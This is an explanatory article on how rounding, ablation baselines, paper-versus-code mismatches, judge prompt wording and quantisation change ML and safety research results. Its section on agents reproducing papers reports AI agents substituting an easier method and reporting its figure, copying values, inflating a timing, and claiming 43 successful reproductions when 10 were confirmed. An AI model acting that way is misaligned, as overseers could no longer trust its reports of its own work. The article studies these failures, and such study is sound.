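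### Probes that hardly changed

Developers have started to use probes to monitor deployed models, where batch sizes and number formats may differ from those used to train the probes. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested whether this matters, using 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes, some linear and others small neural networks, classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe at a batch size of 4 in one format, then tested it at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in every available format.

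When the probes read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons. Khatri also compared verdicts on individual examples, using probes trained in fp32 on the final layer. Only 0.076% of the verdicts at the prompt changed, about one in 1,300.

Probe results changed more often when the probe read the model's own answer. Rounding sometimes makes a model choose a different token, and the probe then reads different text. The table gives separate results for examples whose tokens matched at every position Khatri recorded and for examples whose tokens had diverged.

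| Position the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all examples | Same tokens | Diverged tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

When the tokens matched, verdicts were almost as stable during the answer as at the prompt. The small remaining difference may also come from changed text, because Khatri recorded tokens at only four positions and would have missed tokens that differed elsewhere. In fp32, changing only the batch size altered no tokens and none of 201,960 verdicts.

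As with benchmark answers, changes in a probe's verdicts cancel out when they go in opposite directions, so most of them don't show up in overall accuracy. In Khatri's data, 6,671 verdicts at the 20th token changed from the first class to the second and 6,813 changed the other way. The share of changed verdicts was two to nine times the change in accuracy. If the probe starts flagging one person's message and stops flagging another's, the first person is still affected.

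Probe verdicts rarely changed even though the activations did. Changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations by about 1% of their length in the two larger models, roughly eight times as much as in fp16. The same change altered 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt but 2.1% of next-token choices. Verdicts changed less often because most examples are far from a probe's single threshold, whereas the next token is chosen from about 100,000 and the top two often have similar logits.

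Other ways of reading activations are less robust to numerical error. In bf16, changing the batch size replaced about 3% of an example's ten nearest neighbours at the prompt. A monitor that classifies a prompt by its nearest neighbours would therefore be affected more than a probe.

A number format can also make a run unusable. Gemma-3-4B produced activations too large for fp16, which turned 80% of the stored data into invalid numbers. Khatri excluded those runs, leaving 768 of the original 864 probes.

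Khatri's result doesn't conflict with the first two cases, which measured small differences directly. It is good evidence that rounding does little harm to probes on easy tasks, but safety monitors may be more sensitive because they often have to keep false alarms very low on harder examples, which leaves more cases near the threshold. The batch sizes were also small for a public service. Khatri trained each probe only once, so we can't compare the effect of these changes with that of a new random seed.

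### Softmax precision and sudden generalisation

Rounding in a loss function can affect what a network learns, and researchers may mistake the result for a fact about how networks learn. This happened in research on grokking. A network groks when it memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. Interpretability researchers study grokking because small networks can show the change from memorising to following a general rule.

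A standard task for studying grokking is addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7 because counting restarts after 112. On small training sets, networks usually grokked only with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Several explanations therefore gave weight decay a central role.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding in the softmax was stopping the networks from learning. The training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. If m is the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the combined score of the others (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials), then

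p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

When m is 17, e⁻ᵐ is about 0.00000004. This is less than half the fp32 rounding step above 1, so the computer rounds 1 + e⁻ᵐ to exactly 1. The loss and the gradient p − 1, which would otherwise raise the correct logit, both become zero. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the margin at which it happens in each format: about 5.5 in bf16, 16.6 in fp32 and 36.7 in fp64, a 64-bit format with 52 fraction bits. Each margin equals (fraction bits + 1) × ln 2.

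Once a network answers every training example correctly, scaling up all its logits reduces the loss without changing any answer. Training therefore keeps enlarging the logits, and with them these margins, until rounding removes the gradient.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and counted the collapsed examples. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, which was earlier in fp32 than in fp64. Using fp16 for the softmax made collapse begin earlier and lowered test accuracy. Learning stopped in much the same way when they deliberately set the gradient for the correct answer to zero.

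Higher precision only postponed the problem, and with 40% of the possible sums as training data, even fp64 did not produce grokking. The researchers then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly, which they call StableMax. With this change, networks grokked on three standard tasks without weight decay. This reverses the conclusion that these networks need weight decay to generalise, although StableMax also changes the loss function, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rounding.

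Barron and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the usual loss and rearranging the calculation. They computed the gradient p − 1 as −e⁻ᵐ / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), which keeps the tiny e⁻ᵐ in the numerator, where rounding does not erase it. On a task that adds two squares modulo 97, without weight decay, a network with the standard calculation reached 61% test accuracy, then fell to 23% when it hit the fp32 limit. With the rearranged calculation, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

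The effect was smaller with weight decay. The table gives average test accuracy on addition modulo 31 for different values of Adam's epsilon.

| Loss calculation | Epsilon 10⁻⁸ | Epsilon 10⁻¹² | Epsilon 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, bf16 | 93.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Standard, fp32 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Standard, fp64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Rearranged, bf16 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
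| Rearranged, fp32 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| StableMax, fp32 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

These shifts are a few points, about as much as accuracy varied between seeds with the standard bf16 and fp32 calculations. According to the study, Adam's epsilon matters here because, with weight decay, the margin stops growing near ln(1/ε). For the default epsilon of 10⁻⁸ that is 18.4, just above the fp32 limit of 16.6. For an epsilon of 10⁻⁷ it would be 16.1, so the network would settle before reaching the limit.

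### Loss spikes and false robustness

Softmax Collapse also explains the slingshot mechanism, a pattern in which a trained network's loss repeatedly jumps and recovers. Earlier studies treated this pattern as a natural property of optimisation. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the jumps by converting only the logits to fp64 when computing the loss and keeping the weights in fp32.

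During a collapse, gradients almost vanish and Adam's running average of their squares shrinks. When the gradient for some examples returns, Adam divides it by this small average and takes a step typically about 50 times as large as in the previous epoch. Barron and colleagues found that with weight decay, the spikes only slowed grokking and made it less reliable, although they had looked useful because they sometimes coincide with better test accuracy.

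A related error made some networks look safer than they were. In 2024, Humayun and colleagues reported that networks trained long after memorising their data become resistant to adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. They described this as another form of grokking. The usual attack, PGD, follows the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change, so it can fail just because rounding has corrupted the gradient.

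van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, repeated the experiments. On handwritten digits, the late robustness appeared in fp32 and was absent in fp64. With a different loss function that does not use softmax, it appeared with an Adam epsilon of 10⁻⁸ but not with 10⁻⁴, because the small epsilon had let the update steps become too large.

In ResNet18, a larger image classifier, fp64 only delayed the apparent robustness, because the logits grew fast enough to reach the fp64 limit too. Stronger attacks, including a version of PGD that rescales the logits first, left these networks with almost no correct answers, which contradicts the claim that they had become robust. Some of the digit classifiers kept a little resistance to the stronger attacks, so rounding in the attack does not explain all of their apparent robustness.

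Subtracting nearly equal probabilities causes a separate problem when a student model learns to match a teacher. Barron and colleagues started a student as an exact copy of its teacher, so the gradient should have been zero, but the standard calculation in bf16 gave about 0.001. Adam amplified this error, and the student drifted away from the teacher and became less accurate. The same subtraction occurs when training uses a KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting point.

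All these networks are small, and most of the training runs are unusually long. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme margins and close matches between student and teacher are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training. The results are therefore stronger evidence about research on grokking than about large language models.

### How the baseline changes a circuit's score

A circuit is a set of parts inside a model that researchers believe performs a particular task. To test a circuit, they disable everything outside it, a step called ablation, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. This measure is called the circuit's faithfulness, and it is different from the faithfulness of written reasoning. The score depends on the ablation method and on the quantity they divide by to normalise it.

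The best-known example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 in 2023. The circuit is for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured the gap between the logits for the right and wrong names, and the circuit alone produced 87% of the full model's gap.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways:

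- **What to disable.** Disabling individual connections between parts gave substantially higher scores than disabling whole parts.
- **What to put in its place.** Using an activation from one other prompt gave lower scores than using an average over many prompts.
- **Where to disable it.** Disabling parts at every token position gave lower scores than keeping them active at the positions the circuit specifies.

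Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that disables connections and distinguishes between token positions is closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. Its median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

The order of averaging and dividing matters too. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05 = 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, for an average of 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the scores were much higher, and a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

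The choice of ablation can determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny model, built from a known program, that reports what share of the preceding characters are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection seems necessary when its activation is replaced with zero, because that destroys the position information, but unnecessary when its activation is replaced with the one from another input, because that changes nothing.

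Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic methods for finding circuits failed to recover the correct ones in this model and another like it. But they had defined the correct circuits by replacing activations with zero, while the methods replaced them with activations from other inputs. With matching definitions, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly, although Miller and colleagues had also adapted two of the methods to assess individual connections.

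Many newer studies subtract a baseline before dividing:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline),

where the baseline is the score with everything disabled. Suppose the full model scores 2.0 and the circuit 1.6. With a baseline of 0, faithfulness is 80%. If another kind of ablation gives a baseline of 1.5 and the circuit still scores 1.6, faithfulness is 20%.

The score becomes unstable when the full model barely exceeds the baseline. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 125 of 817 scores fell outside the 0 to 1 range, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that very poor scores on single prompts often come from a small denominator rather than a defect in the circuit.

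*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) suggests that the problem can also change how circuits rank. It reports that, of two circuits of equal size found by the same method, the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes reproduces the model's behaviour less well on new data. The way the test disables the rest of the model affects how often this happens and how large the error is.

A better ablation method doesn't always remove the differences between a circuit and the full model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Replacing the disabled parts with learned constants improved agreement for some circuits in a task about completing Python documentation. Large gaps remained on the task with John and Mary, so the choice of replacement value does not explain why those circuits miss the model's errors.

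## Algorithms and scoring rules restated in different words

There are several ways to follow the instruction to disable everything outside a circuit, and researchers have got different scores by using different ones. Whole algorithms can change in the same way when a paper describes the original code, and again when someone else, now often an AI agent, writes new code from the paper.

Sometimes the cause is a misprint. While rebuilding OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang and colleagues found one in a later OpenAI paper on summarisation (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020). The last layer of a reward model, called the reward head, turns the model's internal values into a single score. Its weights start as random numbers with a mean of zero. In the code, their spread is 1/√(d + 1), where d is the number of internal values, but the paper omits the square root and gives 1/(d + 1). If d is 1,600, the spread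 is 0.025 using the code's formula and 0.0006 using the paper's, which is 40 times smaller.

The notation makes this worse. Both formulas appear as the second number in N(0, ·), the usual shorthand for a normal distribution, where some writers put the standard deviation and others the variance. A reader who takes the printed formula as a variance gets a standard deviation of 0.025 after all, so two careful readers could build different reward heads from the same line.

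Huang and colleagues report no effect of the misprint on any result, and OpenAI's released code has the square root. Before computing log-probabilities, the 2019 program divides the logits by the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is. This step is easier to overlook, but in an informal test without it, KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

Conventions also differ between programs, as with the two forms of Adam. OpenAI's 2019 program kept generating text up to a fixed length even after the model produced its end-of-text token. OpenAI's later summarisation code stops at that token, and Hugging Face's library can too unless the user changes a setting.

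### What a description has to contain

Suppose a paper's instructions are to drop the lowest-scoring 10% of 25 examples. Two programs can both follow these instructions and drop different examples. Ten percent of 25 is 2.5, so one program may drop two examples and the other three. If several examples have the same score, the programs may also choose different ones to drop.

*Which Algorithm Specification Formats Help Language Models Implement Machine Learning Algorithms?* (Kato and Kato, 2026) tested how well language models fill such gaps. It described five machine learning tasks in seven formats: ordinary prose, pseudocode typeset in LaTeX, pseudocode as it looks when copied from a PDF, Markdown fields, the data formats YAML and JSON, and Python stubs, which give a function's name and inputs but leave its body empty. Three models wrote 4,020 implementations under four experimental settings.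 Hidden tests then checked details such as tie-breaking, numerical rules, array shapes and the handling of invalid input.

When the descriptions contained only the core information, LaTeX pseudocode helped most on average, with YAML and ordinary prose close behind. With complete information, the format made no difference for GPT-5.4 mini, the strongest of the three models, but it still mattered for two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Python stubs did not consistently help, even though they specify the function's inputs.

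Kato and Kato conclude that authors should write out the numerical rules and boundary cases instead of relying on a format to convey them. That fits the GPT-5.4 mini result, but the small models' results show that complete content isn't always enough. They also scored only first attempts, so an agent that can test and revise its code might do better.

A second experiment, *SpecFirst* (2026), varied the format of descriptions that agents wrote themselves. The agents built programs from scratch, either directly or after writing a specification. The pass rate was 55.9% without a specification, 60.7% with one in a format the agent chose, and 61.7% with one in a formal template called OpenSpec. Specifications with fixed Markdown headings did best.

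### When the paper and the code disagree

A complete description can still be wrong about what the program does. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents compare 36 papers from the machine learning conference ICML with their released code. The agents extracted what each paper required, then located the code that implemented it. They recorded a contradiction only if the code did something other than what the paper explicitly stated. They separately logged missing code and points the paper did not specify.

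They found 238 contradictions, which touched 669 separate published results. The table shows the seven largest categories. One result can fall under several.

| What the paper and code disagree about | Contradictions | Results touched |
|---|---|---|
| Settings such as the learning rate | 41 | 287 |
| Training objective | 41 | 400 |
| Data | 40 | 298 |
| Architecture | 33 | 209 |
| Evaluation procedure | 30 | 261 |
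| Training procedure | 22 | 176 |
| Metric | 21 | 112 |

In one case the paper describes a distance but the code squares it, which makes training concentrate more on large errors. The slope of a distance x is 1 whatever its size, so errors of 5 and 0.1 produce equally large gradients. The slope of x² is 2x, so after squaring, the gradient from the larger error is 50 times that from the smaller one.

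These counts are leads to follow up, because no human checked the 238 findings and Wang and colleagues did not measure how much any of them changed a result. A tenfold difference in the learning rate, for example, might ruin a model or barely affect it.

It is also unclear whether to trust the paper or the code when they conflict. Wang and colleagues follow the paper. But the paper with the tenfold difference gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, while its released training scripts and 171 saved run settings all use 10⁻³. This suggests that the published figures came from runs at 10⁻³. If so, following the paper would test a different experiment from the one that produced them.

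### Four details found only in code

An example from outside alignment shows how much can depend on that choice. LeWorldModel is a world model, a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change so that a planner can choose actions. The original paper reports that it reaches about 87% of goals in TwoRoom, a simple test in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door. For *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the system from the paper and the released material instead of running the original training script.

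The first attempts did not converge. Singh then compared the new program with the original source code, element by element, and found four decisive details that were missing from the released configuration files.

| What the original code does | What Singh's first version did | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies all five actions taken between two frames | Supplied one of the five | The implied movement was off by 25.6 units, when a typical movement is 13.3 |
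| Sets the action input to ten numbers (five actions of two numbers each) | Used two numbers | Follows from the first detail |
| Rescales pixels by the average and spread of ImageNet, a large image collection | Divided pixels by 255 | With the authors' own weights, prediction error was 12 times as large |
| Rescales actions by their average and spread, after removing missing values | Used raw actions | Not measured separately |

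With all four problems corrected, prediction error on unseen data fell to 1/36 of the level where training had stalled. Singh's model reached 47 of 50 goals, and the original released weights reached 42 on the same episodes. That difference is too small to show that Singh's model is better, and every figure comes from one random seed.

The test also existed in two versions. The paper's appendix places the goal 100 frames ahead and allows 150 steps, while the released configuration places it 25 frames ahead and allows 50. The paper's weights reached 14% of goals under the first version and 84% under the second, and only the second is close to the published 87%. Anyone who followed the appendix would conclude that the method hardly works, the opposite of the paper's result. The appendix also calls for a randomly chosen starting point, which is impossible with a goal 100 frames ahead because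 the longest recordings have 101 frames and so allow only one starting point.

For LeWorldModel, following the paper instead of the code would have given the wrong answer. Singh points out that rerunning the original script would have hidden the problem, because the script already contains the four details.

### Agents that rebuild a method

AI agents often don't keep looking for the cause when a rebuilt system fails, as Singh did. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The best agent reproduced 41% of results when the paper came with code, data and trained weights, and 27% when the weights were missing. When there was no code and the agent had to write it from the paper, the best rate was 15%.

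The most common mistake, and the main failure in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the method, or part of it, without checking that any stage matched the paper's numbers. In one run, an agent running MiniMax-M2.7 rebuilt an image classifier's baseline, the standard method that the paper set out to improve on. Its copy scored 54.21%, against 61.4% in the paper. The agent printed both figures, then added the paper's new method to the faulty baseline.

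| | Paper | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.4% | 54.2% |
| With the new method | 65.9% | 40.8% |

The method gains 4.5 points in the paper but loses 13 in the agent's version. Someone who saw only the agent's figures would conclude that the method hurts performance, but the baseline also failed, so something was already wrong before the method was added.

In 46 runs, the agent mainly ran a different experiment from the one it had to reproduce. One run used an interpretability paper on whether circuits are complete. Before writing any code, the agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replaced the required circuit-finding method with another, partly because the substitute was "the cleanest to implement". It never measured the required method and reported the substitute's figure instead.

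Released code can mislead agents too. In the repository for a technique called LayerNorm Scaling, the program converted the name of the chosen option to lower case, "lns", but compared it with "LNS", so the technique never ran. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the error by comparing the repository with an older copy of the code and, before training, confirmed that the repaired option changed the model's output. The technique then lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 25.07 to 24.93. The paper reports a larger drop, from 26.73 to 25.76. The agent trained each version only once, so variation between random seeds could explain the gap.

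Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost and ran each agent once per paper, so their rates are a poor guide to what the best current agents can do. They also had no human reproductions to compare with, so errors in the papers may explain some of the 76 runs that followed the right procedure but missed the target.

Stronger models also go wrong when the description has gaps. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a paper that reports how far four learned formulas are from the correct ones but does not specify how to combine the four distances. The model added them and got 60. Averaging them gives 15, which a later attempt reported once the instructions specified an average.

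They then gave the models such decisions in writing, along with repaired code, a working software environment and scripts to launch each experiment. Average success across four models rose from 76.4% to 92.6%, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 21.6 points to 3.9. Much of the difference between models therefore came from how well they guessed or repaired what was missing. The test covered only results that people had already reproduced, so these rates can't be compared with those in *RECLAIM*.

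In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 published figures on immigration and support for social policy. Both matched all 72 when they had the original code. Given only the methods, they reproduced the exact figures about 1% of the time or less, but got the direction and statistical significance right in 69% and 78% of cases. Four choices about the sample appeared only in the code, including how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" to a question about income. Most of the missing details changed the results without reversing them.

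According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, participants in a 19-day event used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 of them, about 11%.

### Rewording a safety judge's instructions

Safety benchmarks often use a language-model judge to apply the scoring rule and decide whether each answer is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much the result depends on the wording of the judge's instructions.

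Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in a benchmark called HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6, itself one of the six, then judged every answer under 12 prompts. Each prompt asked it either to assess each claim in an answer separately or to give one overall verdict, and either described the judge as an experienced safety expert or did not. Zhang wrote three versions of each of these four combinations. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the requested behaviour.

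| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest | Largest change from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 |

The prompts that gave DeepSeek V3 its lowest and highest rates also differed in structure and in whether they described an expert. The last column compares only prompts that match on both, and most of the change remains. For example, on the same answers, DeepSeek V3's rate was 20.3% with "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

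Zhang suggests that some descriptions of the expert made the judge stricter. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3 also had its highest rate under the third version in the two combinations with no expert.

The ranking of the models changed less than their rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. On average, switching from one prompt to another reversed the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models, and the reversals were between models with similar rates. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all six prompts that assessed claims separately, but safer under two of the six that asked for an overall verdict.

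A developer who compares models under one fixed prompt will usually get the same ranking whichever prompt they choose, unless the models are close. Comparing scores across papers is much riskier because the prompts may differ. GLM-5 scored 21.1% with one wording, and DeepSeek V3 scored 13.3% with another. A reader who took these figures from two papers would think DeepSeek V3 was the safer model, although it did worse than GLM-5 under every prompt.

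Most of the variation probably came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. On these requests, the rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with 4.3 points on chemical and biological weapons and none on harassment. People can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song is harmful, so the prompt's wording can affect those judgments more. The 24-point range for DeepSeek V3 is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain its score is on the most dangerous requests.

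Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt is most accurate. One of its tables also seems to be wrong. The table for a check on unreadable verdicts lists a range of 6.4 points for GLM-5, but the main results list 18.6. Its averages are close to those of a second experiment with three judges, so Zhang may have computed the table from the wrong data.

### Has a restatement reversed an alignment comparison?

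There seems to be no well-documented case in which paraphrasing an algorithm reversed a comparison between alignment methods, though a systematic search might find one. CIS, the correction for training-inference mismatch, comes close, because leaving out the small floor added to its main formula makes it do worse than no correction. But this result comes from the CIS paper itself, and there is no known published comparison based on the incomplete formula.

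A coding error changed Hugging Face's published comparison of three training methods, DPO, IPO (identity preference optimisation) and KTO. IPO is an alternative to DPO that trains the gap between preferred and rejected answers towards a fixed target. Hugging Face's TRL library added up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, but IPO needed their average. After Hugging Face corrected the comparison in early 2024, IPO performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO on paired preferences. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives*, a guide for practitioners, told readers to install TRL's development version to use IPO "due to a discrepancy", which may refer to the same error.

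With a common setting, the target is 5. For 200-token answers, a total gap of 5 is only 0.025 per token, so the faulty version stopped pushing the answers apart when the gap was 200 times too small. Both versions fit the description "match the gap in log-probability to the target".

### Is experiment code easy to verify?

If AI agents are to do alignment research, someone has to check that their code does what the researchers intended. Some researchers divide tasks into crisp ones, where a correct result is easy to recognise, and fuzzy ones, where recognising one takes judgement. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al.) gives writing the code for an experiment as an example of a crisp task, but acknowledges that such tasks contain many judgement calls about details.

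Critics object that the label fits programming contests, which have an automatic checker, better than experiments, whose descriptions leave things out. An experiment's author may not discover a missing rule until the data contain a tie or a missing value.

The reproduction studies give some support to both sides. Some errors are easy to spot. The gap between the rebuilt baseline's score and the paper's 61.4% showed that the MiniMax run had gone wrong, although the agent did not act on it. But this comparison requires a trusted earlier score, which a new experiment does not have.

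Even a matching number can be misleading. When Gemini 3.8 Flash worked from the original code in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, 869 of its results fell within the accepted range. An AI auditor that inspected the code and logs rejected 173 of them because, for example, the agent had copied a value or measured something else. One agent reported 206 seconds for a step that had taken 32.5 because it had extrapolated from part of the data.

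The AI auditors also missed some invalid outcomes. Two people reviewed 818 outcomes and judged 39 invalid. One auditor caught 31 of the 39 and the other caught 24, and each wrongly rejected four valid outcomes. Agents' own reports were even less reliable. In Salunkhe and colleagues' test, MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successful reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 10 successes among all its runs.

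Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields, later experiments expose mistakes in the earlier ones they build on. They don't think alignment can rely on this, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Researchers are also more likely to look for a bug when a result disappoints them than when it confirms their hopes.

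Correct code can still lead to an unsound conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, in 20 independent runs. With a neutral prompt, 10% of the runs concluded that it does. When the prompt told the agent to look for results that supported the hypothesis, 90% reached that conclusion, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent mostly did this by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, which a review of the statistical code alone could miss.

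## How researchers and labs find these errors

Most of these errors are hard to spot by reading code, because a wrong constant or a misaligned list usually still produces a believable number. Researchers more often find them by rerunning part of the experiment with one thing changed. The table lists seven checks, roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
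| Rerun the experiment unchanged | Variation between runs | Errors that repeat exactly |
| Compare results item by item, and read some of them | Changes that cancel out in the average, scoring mistakes | Errors in numbers that people can't judge by eye |
| Match logits and early training metrics to a trusted program | Different formulas, defaults or kernels | Errors that both programs share |
| Recompute a sample in fp32 | Rounding errors | Wrong formulas, labels or indices |
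| Change the suspected constant | Results that depend on an arbitrary setting | Constants that nobody suspects |
| Add a control that cannot contain the effect | False effects created by the measurement | False effects that the control was not built to detect |
| Write a second implementation | Bugs in one program | Flawed data, or a plan that both programs follow |

Researchers check for errors in a different order when runs are hard to repeat, because redoing a month of training takes far more time and compute than rewriting the program that scores the result.

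### Separating quantisation from other changes

A developer who quantises a model usually compares it with the bf16 original. The two tests always use separately started servers and may also use different engines, batch sizes or kernels, yet developers usually attribute the whole difference in results to quantisation. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured each of these sources of difference on the same 2,400 questions in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*.

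The researchers used two of Cloudflare's decision models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. These models choose from a fixed set of options, for example when deciding whether an AI agent should call a tool, so changed decisions are easy to count. The researchers isolated the effect of a restart by starting a new server with identical settings, and the effect of the engine by running the bf16 model in three engines. They isolated the effect of quantisation by comparing each quantised version with the bf16 version in the same engine.

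| What changed | Decisions changed, 9B model | Decisions changed, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, bf16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, bf16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
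| Quantisation to 8 bits, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

Quantising to 4 bits changed 3.8 to 7 times as many decisions as the largest other source. The 8-bit effects were closer to the noise but still clearly larger than the other sources in 29 of 32 comparisons.

Whether the weakest effects look like noise depends on the choice of noise floor. In llama.cpp, 8-bit quantisation changed 21 of the smaller model's decisions. Restarting llama.cpp changed none, so restart noise in that engine can't explain the 21 changes. They would look like noise if compared with the 20 changes caused by restarting the 4-bit vLLM server.

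One restart may not be enough to measure the floor. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 27B model's 4-bit vLLM server a third time, its decisions differed from the second run's on 4 questions and from the first run's on 22. They could not establish why, though the first run had compiled its program from scratch and worked through a longer list of questions. All the vLLM runs handled 16 requests at a time, so the restart figures include some variation from batching.

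The kernel change is easy to make by accident. The version of Hugging Face's transformers library used in the study picks one of three implementations for these layers, depending on which other packages are installed, and does not report which one it used. Installing an unrelated package could therefore change 10 to 14 decisions in 2,400. The researchers blocked the optional package in some runs and added counters in others to confirm that its kernel had run.

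Before analysing the quantisation results, the researchers predicted that the 8-bit vLLM version would differ from the original no more than a restart does, and that changing engines would matter at least as much as 8-bit quantisation. Both predictions failed. The study covers two related models on one type of machine, so its figures can't serve as a noise floor for other experiments. In tests by Pape and colleagues, software defaults alone changed a score by more than 10 points.

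Comparing accuracy alone would have missed much of the change. On the full set of 31,275 questions, the 27B model's 4-bit llama.cpp version changed 1,000 decisions. It turned 436 correct answers into wrong ones and 430 wrong answers into correct ones, and replaced 134 wrong answers with other wrong answers, so the total number of correct answers fell by only six. The researchers compared every version with the bf16 original in transformers, so these figures also include any effect of changing engines.

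### Deciding whether a two-point difference is real

Suppose a developer tests a model on 500 harmful prompts before and after quantising it. Refusals fall from 420 to 410, a drop of two percentage points. The developer then restarts each server twice and repeats the test.

| Run | Refusals, original | Refusals, quantised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 410 |
| 2 | 418 | 411 |
| 3 | 421 | 408 |

Each version's score varies by only 3 prompts between runs, and the original's lowest score is 7 prompts above the quantised version's highest. Restart noise is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

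However, all six runs used the same 500 prompts, and a different set might give a different result. To estimate this uncertainty, the developer compares the first two runs prompt by prompt. Suppose the quantised version answered 25 prompts that the original refused, and refused 15 that the original answered. The refusal rate then fell by 10 prompts, or 2 percentage points. If changes in both directions were equally likely, 40 changes would typically produce a net change of √40, or about 6.3 prompts (1.3 points). A 95% confidence interval for the drop therefore runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points.

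The developer can conclude that quantisation reduced refusals on these 500 prompts, but not that it would do so on harmful prompts in general. With 5,000 prompts and the same rates of change, the interval would narrow, running from 1.2 to 2.8 points, which would support the broader claim.

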